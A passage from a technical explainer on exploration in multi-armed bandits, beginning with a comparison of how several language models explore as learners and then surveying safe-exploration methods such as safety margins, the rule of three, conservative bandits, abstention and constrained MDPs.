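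| Learner | Repeats, simulated problem | Final choice, simulated problem | Final choice, protein problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

The scripted rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries similar candidates. Karim and Keon chose that number after seeing which one worked best, so the rule has an advantage. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the rule on the protein problem, with a small, uncertain lead.

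Karim and Keon split each learner's loss into two parts, which would be useful in other tests too. *Exploration loss* is the difference between the best candidate overall and the best one the learner measured. *Selection loss* is the difference between the best one it measured and the one it finally chose. For the three models with the most repeats, the loss was mainly exploration loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher selection loss than the scripted rule, and in 78% of its runs on the simulated problem, it had measured its final choice only once.

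The two kinds of loss need different remedies. In the three models that repeated too much, a summary of each candidate's average changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, although such a summary had helped GPT-4 in 2024. Offering these models ten untried candidates cut the repeats sharply, and on the protein problem it improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, re-testing its leading candidates in the last round recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss.

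### Fault or sensible choice

Committing early can be reasonable if few rounds remain. In the test with two assistants, choosing one at random and never switching loses an average of 2.5 correct answers over 50 questions. Trying each assistant about eight times before committing, which is close to the best trial size, loses about 2.0, only half an answer fewer. Over 10,000 questions, the random choice loses 500 and a well-sized trial about 36. Two peaks after 50 rounds therefore suggest that the model may do badly in long runs, but they don't prove that it chose badly in short ones. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) similarly notes that its own short test did not meet the conditions for the standard algorithms' guarantees.

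The prompt in that test did not state the number of rounds, so the models could not have planned for 50. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the *Horizon Task*, a psychology experiment that a tester can adapt to check whether a learner takes the run length into account. Participants make four prescribed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. They have the same information before the first free choice in both cases, but exploring is useful only if more choices follow. For a language model, the tester could present identical histories, say that 10 rounds remain in some prompts and 1,000 in others, and compare the model's next choices. A model that explores no more with 1,000 rounds left than with 10 isn't planning for the run length.

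This comparison needs identical histories because a single choice depends heavily on the preceding data. In the 2024 study, the UCB rule chose the least-sampled arm in 46% of cases after random histories, but in only 9% after histories it had generated itself.

Some failures to explore are faults even in short runs. When one assistant was right 10% of the time and the other 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still often sent nearly every question to the worse one, which loses about 20 correct answers in 50 rounds. A short horizon can't explain why the models did worse than simple rules, because JafariRaviz and colleagues told the models their budget and the rules used the same number of queries.

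## Exploring safely when harm is measured with noise

Exploration can do harm when trying an arm might injure a patient, damage a robot or drive customers away. A learner that keeps trying arms it is uncertain about causes such harm whenever one of them turns out to be bad. It must also estimate both the average reward and the average harm of each arm, and it can usually measure the harm only by risking it.

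In the standard model, every pull gives a noisy reward and a noisy *cost*, which measures harm. An arm is *safe* if its expected cost is at most a limit τ. Suppose the web shop also chooses among several e-mails to send its customers. The reward is a sale, and the cost is 1 if the customer unsubscribes and 0 otherwise. The shop allows an unsubscription rate of at most 1%, so τ = 0.01.

### The margin takes the place of the gap

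An arm's *safety margin*, m, is the distance between its expected cost and the limit. To judge whether an arm is safe, the learner compares the arm's average cost with τ, much as it compares two averages to find the better arm. The average of n costs has a standard error of σ/√n, so it falls on the wrong side of the limit with probability Φ(−m√n/σ). Keeping this probability at a set level takes

n = z²(σ/m)²

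samples, with the same z as before. That is half the number per arm needed to rank two arms with a gap of m, because the limit is a known number and only one average is noisy. With m = 0.1, σ = 1 and a 5% error, it is 271 samples, and halving the margin raises it to 1,082.

An arm exactly on the limit has a measured average below it half the time, so an operator usually needs a stricter rule than accepting every arm whose average is below the limit. Accepting an arm on the limit only 5% of the time, while still accepting an arm with margin m 95% of the time, takes four times as many samples as the simpler rule. That is about 3,100 recipients for an e-mail that makes 0.5% of them unsubscribe, and about 24,000 for one that makes 0.8% unsubscribe. Rejecting an e-mail with a rate of 1.2% at the same error rates takes about 29,000 recipients, of whom about 350 will have unsubscribed, 60 more than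 the limit allows.

Sometimes only the final choice has to be safe. In *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2022), the learner looks for the arm with the highest mean among those whose reward variance is below a limit. It uses confidence bounds to sort the arms into those that meet the limit, those that break it and those still undecided. It stops sampling an arm that clearly breaks the limit or clearly has a lower mean than an arm known to meet it. The easier of these two tests is enough to exclude a bad arm, and the best arm has to pass both. The algorithm works without prior knowledge of the gaps between means or the distances of the variances from the limit, and its sample count is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. But it samples risky arms as freely as any others until it has excluded them, which is acceptable only if one more sample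 of a risky arm does little damage.

### Rare harm

When harm is severe, the limit may be as low as 1 in 10,000, and most tests end without any harm. If an arm does harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n harmless trials, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For other confidence levels, the 3 becomes ln(1/α), where α is the permitted error.

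| Confidence | Upper limit after n harmless trials | Trials to certify 1 in 1,000 | Trials to certify 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 4.6/n | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 99.9% | 6.9/n | 6,900 | 69,000 |

These numbers grow with the inverse of the limit rather than its inverse square, because an arm that never does harm has no noise in its harm measurements. For an arm that does a little harm, the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between its harm rate and the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of 30,000 harmless trials is only 22%, so this test would usually reject a safe arm. A test that accepts such an arm 95% of the time, and an arm at the limit only 5% of the time, needs over 300,000 trials.

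A safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, illustrates the problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to include 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases among these patients, so they added control groups.

The rule gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, not an estimate of it. After 300 harmless trials the limit is 1%, even if the arm never does harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects, some can look more common than they are.

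The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. If a monitor catches only half of all cases, the number of trials needed doubles to 60,000. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Repeating the same 100 situations 300 times each gives little information about situations the test left out.

### Trying only what is probably safe

A natural rule is to be pessimistic about harm and optimistic about reward. The learner computes an upper confidence bound on each arm's cost, rules out every arm whose bound exceeds the limit, and picks the remaining arm with the highest upper bound on reward. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) analysed this rule and pointed out that the learner never tries an untested arm, because that arm could have any cost. If the arms are unrelated, pulling the others gives no information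 about it. The learner therefore needs one arm it knows is safe and some way to approach the others gradually.

One way is to take small steps. Suppose the actions are drug doses, speeds or other adjustable quantities, and the expected cost is linear in them. Moving a fraction γ of the way from a safe action with cost c₀ to a new action with cost at most C gives a cost of at most (1 − γ)c₀ + γC. The largest step that is sure to be safe is

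γ = (τ − c₀)/(C − c₀).

With τ = 0.10, c₀ = 0.04 and C = 0.50, the learner can move 13% of the way from the safe action to the new one. It learns more about the new action's harm with each step. Once it has lowered C to 0.16, it can go halfway, and once C is 0.10 or less, it can take the new action itself. This requires every point between the two actions to be available, which is true of doses but not of separate drugs.

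With unrelated arms, the learner can use a lottery that picks an untested arm with a small probability and the safe arm otherwise. If costs lie between 0 and 1, an untested arm costs at most 1, so in this example the learner can pick it 6.25% of the time. The expected cost of each decision stays within the limit, but whoever receives the untested arm bears its full risk. A shop could accept this when the harm is an unsubscription, but a hospital could not when a drug might kill.

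Both versions pay for caution in regret. With K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the lottery's regret over T rounds is at most of order

((1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·√(KT),

up to logarithmic factors, where r₀ is the safe arm's expected reward. The bound is therefore higher if the safe arm is a poor one or lies close to the limit.

If the safe arm's cost is unknown, the learner can start by playing only that arm. The rule in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), an earlier version of this work, continues until the arm's average cost is below the limit by three times a confidence width that assumes σ = 1. Out of a million rounds, this takes about 50,000 if the margin is 0.1 and about 200,000 if it is 0.05.

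A limit on the expected cost still allows high costs in individual rounds. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs. In their model, a drug's effect at a given dose is a known fraction g, from 0 for no dose to 1 for a full dose, and it multiplies both the average toxicity and its noise. If the average toxicity at full dose is c and the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant s, the toxicity stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

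g·(c + s√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose c = 1, s = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. A limit on the expected toxicity allows g = 0.8. If the noise is symmetric, the actual toxicity then exceeds the limit in half of patients. Requiring the actual toxicity to stay within the limit with 99% probability reduces g to 0.5. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, limiting the realised cost led to far fewer violations.

Their learner doesn't need to know any safe dose other than zero. A zero dose provides no information, so the learner chooses its first dose using a prior upper limit on the average toxicity. If that limit is 4 in this example, the first dose can have g = 0.17. Small doses are as informative as large ones in their model because the noise shrinks along with the dose. If the noise came from the measuring instrument and stayed the same at every dose, estimating toxicity at g = 0.17 would take about 33 times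 as many samples as at full dose.

### Paying for exploration with a safe default

Some limits apply to a running total, so a learner can build up a margin before it experiments. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company whose total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what it would usually have earned by that time. The company has a default arm with a known average reward.

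Suppose the shop's default is the bottom button, with a sales rate of 5.0%, and the shop must keep at least 90% of the expected sales from that button. Each visitor who sees the default adds 0.005 expected sales to a budget for testing. The untested top button might sell nothing, so showing it to one visitor can use as much as 0.045 of that budget. The shop therefore needs about nine visitors on the default for every early visitor on the new button.

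Testing the new button uses less of the budget as evidence accumulates. Its true rate is 5.2%, so after about 2,700 visitors a 95% lower bound on that rate typically passes 4.5%, and showing the button no longer uses any of the budget. A bound that holds at every round is wider and takes longer to pass 4.5%. Learning which button is better takes about 65,000 visitors per button. Safety is easier to establish because the new button's rate is 0.7 percentage points above 4.5%, while the two buttons' rates differ by only 0.2 points.

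Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the arm that the UCB rule would choose in each round and calculates a lower bound on the budget if it pulls that arm. It pulls the arm if the bound is not negative, and otherwise plays the default. Up to logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret over n rounds is of order

√(Kn) + K/(aμ₀),

where a is the fraction of reward that the operator can afford to lose and μ₀ is the default's mean. The first term is the usual regret, and the second is the price of the constraint. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid such a price. A simpler plan, which builds up the whole budget before exploring, multiplies the usual regret by 1/(aμ₀) instead. In simulations with a = 0.1, Conservative UCB was eventually almost as good as the ordinary UCB rule.

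This approach makes sense only if past gains can make up for present losses. That is reasonable for a company's revenue, but successful treatment of earlier patients doesn't compensate a later one for an injury. The budget also covers only expected rewards, so an unlucky series of rewards can take the actual total below the limit.

### Discarding unsafe arms

If no arm is known to be safe, the learner can't avoid harm altogether, but it can limit how often it pulls unsafe arms. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study a setting where each pull either does damage or doesn't. Their learner starts with all the arms and removes those that prove unsafe.

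If the limit is zero, the learner discards an arm the first time it does damage. An unsafe arm that does damage with probability p on each pull lasts for 1/p pulls on average and does damage once. A safe arm never does damage, so the learner never discards one by mistake.

With a limit above zero, one harmful result proves little. The learner then uses a one-sided version of Wald's sequential test. It compares how likely the arm's record would be if the damage rate were exactly at the limit μ with how likely it would be at a lower rate, μ − ε, and discards the arm when the ratio reaches 1/α. Suppose the limit is 1%, ε is 0.5% and α is 5%. On a logarithmic scale, each harmful result adds 0.69, each harmless one subtracts 0.005, and the learner discards the arm at 3.0. An arm that does damage 10% of the time lasts about 50 pulls. For any unsafe arm, the expected number of pulls is at most

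1 + ln(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε),

where kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no rewards with those probabilities. Here the bound is about 1,540 pulls, or about 15 harmful results for an arm just over the limit. If ε is 0.2% instead, it rises to about 12,800 pulls, since the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of ε.

The operator has to balance these harms against the loss of good arms. If an arm's damage rate is at most μ − ε, the test discards it with probability at most α. Raising α or ε removes unsafe arms sooner, but a higher α discards more safe arms, and a higher ε leaves more safe arms outside this guarantee. The test never declares an arm safe, and an arm that survives may only lack enough evidence of harm so far.

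Castellano and colleagues show that the expected number of pulls of unsafe arms stays below a constant however long the run, and they contrast this with regret, which keeps growing. The number stays bounded because the learner only has to decide whether each arm is above or below the safety limit, and it never needs to recheck an arm it has discarded.

### Abstaining when an error is irreparable

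All these methods assume that a single mistake does limited damage. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, drop this assumption. In each round, their learner sees an input and either *commits* by following an existing policy or *abstains* and receives a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

Such a problem can't be solved without further assumptions. Liaw and Plaut cite the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the learner can only guess which of two actions has an unlimited positive reward and which has an unlimited negative one. They therefore assume that the policy works well on a familiar input, and that its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. At distance d, the expected reward can then be at most about Ld lower.

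They proved that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Standard bandit algorithms commit in the first round because they start by trying every arm. The second result is that no algorithm can do well if every input is far away. The policy might earn 1 on all these inputs or lose a huge amount on each of them. Committing even once risks the huge loss, while abstaining gives up the possible reward and doesn't reveal which case is true.

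The algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. Inside the region, it commits unless the evidence already shows that committing is harmful. The region grows with the planned length of the run, so the algorithm tolerates larger single losses in longer runs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

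The guarantee depends on a distance measure that reflects risk. A self-driving car may meet a scene that looks almost the same as a familiar one except for a child at the roadside, and a measure based on overall visual similarity would treat the new scene as trusted. Unlike with the fallback methods, the learner doesn't need to know a safety margin or a limit on the damage one step can do. The learner can also ask a human supervisor for help and abstain until one is available.

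### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, harm depends on the whole sequence of actions. A *constrained Markov decision process* models this with states, actions that affect the next state, a reward for each step, and a second signal whose expected total must be at least b. The learner looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that earns as much reward as possible while meeting this requirement. The Slater constant, ζ, is the largest margin by which any policy's expected total of the second signal can exceed b.

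*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares two versions of this task. In one, the final policy may fall short of both the best reward and the required total b by up to ε. In the other, it may lose up to ε of reward but must not break the constraint. Both versions assume a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. The table shows the number of samples up to logarithmic factors, along with later results from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025).

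| Setting | Violations up to ε allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| S states, A actions, horizon H (Vaswani and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Long-run average reward (Wei and colleagues) | SAM/ε² | SAM/(ε²ζ²) |
| Linear in d features, horizon H (Liu and colleagues) | d²H⁴/ε² | d²H⁶/(ε²ζ²) |

H is the effective number of steps, and M measures how long early events keep affecting later ones. The bound in the first row and first column matches the number of samples needed to learn without any constraint, so a constraint that allows small violations requires almost no extra samples. Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound for the second column, so the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable in that setting.

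The factor comes from the need for a buffer. If the learner knows each policy's constraint total only to within e, it has to aim for b + e to be sure of reaching b. It can do so by following the safest policy, whose margin is ζ, in a fraction e/ζ of attempts, which loses up to He/ζ of reward. Keeping this loss below ε requires e to be at most εζ/H, so the learner needs H/ζ times the accuracy and (H/ζ)² times as many samples. If rewards and constraint values are averages between 0 and 1, the H disappears. With ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the learner then needs an accuracy of 0.005 instead of 0.05, which takes 100 times as many samples.

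Tolerating a violation of ε can thus save a great deal, but it makes sense only if the violation does no serious damage. Going 1% over an average power budget may be harmless, but a 1% rise in fatal crashes means more people die.

These bounds protect only the final policy, because breaking the constraint in a simulator does no harm. In the real environment, the policies used during learning must also be safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first runs only a known safe policy to estimate its safety margin, then explores with policies that the estimate shows to be safe. The method in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) must first find a safe baseline. It then runs this baseline between exploratory attempts, and the proof bounds the number of baseline runs needed.

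Other methods keep a distance from the limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) adds a buffer to the constraint and shrinks it during the run. A larger buffer lowers violations but increases regret, so it is most useful early on, when the estimates are poor. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits each update to using at most half of the lower confidence bound on any margin. The method learns by trying slightly altered versions of its policy. With high probability, every policy it runs, including the altered versions, keeps a minimum margin, which also lets the operator fix the sample sizes in advance.

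### When caution stops learning

Wu and colleagues describe safe exploration as a chicken-and-egg problem, since a learner that can't risk a loss can't discover a better arm. Caution about harm can therefore cause the same learning failures as the greedy rule does with reward. If a safe arm does harm several times early on by chance, the learner's upper bound on its harm rises above the limit and the learner stops sampling it, so the estimate stays too high. The UCB rule eventually returns to a neglected arm because the arm's bonus grows, but a growing upper bound on harm makes the learner less likely to return.

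With α = 5%, the sequential test may also discard the best arm in up to one run in twenty, even if that arm is well within the limit. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this can add as much as 5,000 to the expected regret, compared with the Lai–Robbins minimum of 276 for σ = 1. Setting α to one in a million makes the addition negligible, but it raises the bound on pulls of each unsafe arm from about 1,540 to 7,100 in the earlier example, with 71 harmful results instead of 15 for an arm just over the limit.

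Caution also distorts the comparison of rewards. The ordinary UCB rule works because the best arm always looks at least as good as it really is. If the best action lies outside the set that the learner considers safe, the learner can take only a partial step towards it, and the ordinary bonus may not make that step look better than staying with the safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by making the reward bonus larger than the cost bonus. With an unscaled cost bonus, they multiply the reward bonus by

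1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

If the safe action earns 0.5, this factor is about 4 when the margin is 0.3 and about 18 when it is 0.06. The learner stays strict about harm but tests the edge of the safe set much more readily.

Another remedy is to begin with a period of exploring only among actions known to be safe, as *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) does. If the best action lies a known distance inside the safety limit, this period adds regret that grows only with ln(T), and total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation of one problem, regret grew much faster without this period.

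### What simulators and earlier data can replace

A simulator lets the learner try harmful actions at no risk. Liu and colleagues distinguish simulators that are the task itself, such as a video game, from those that stand in for it, such as the driving simulator CARLA. In a stand-in, the estimated harm has a bias that more simulation can't reduce. If the bias may be as large as B, an arm with margin m has a usable margin of only m − B. With m = 0.1 and B = 0.06, the usable margin is 0.04, which takes 6.25 times as many samples as a margin of 0.1. If B is 0.1 or more, no amount of simulation is enough. 30,000 harmless runs show that the harm rate is at most about 1 in 10,000 only for the simulator.

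A stand-in is therefore better for ruling arms out than for certifying them as safe. It can be used to remove arms whose harm is far above the limit before anyone tries them, and to re-examine arms that were excluded because of unlucky early results. The remaining arms still need real trials, starting with small doses or a small share of decisions where possible.

Earlier data can replace the first phase of several methods. A company that has used its current strategy for years already knows that strategy's average reward and cost, so it can skip the 50,000 rounds of the earlier example. Past studies can supply the dose-response curve that Dragazis and Pacchiano's method requires. Harmless past trials also count towards the rule of three, so 20,000 of them would leave 10,000 to run. They count only if the conditions were the same and somebody would have recorded any harm. Side effects often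 go unrecorded when reporting is voluntary, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reporting rates to decide how common a side effect is.
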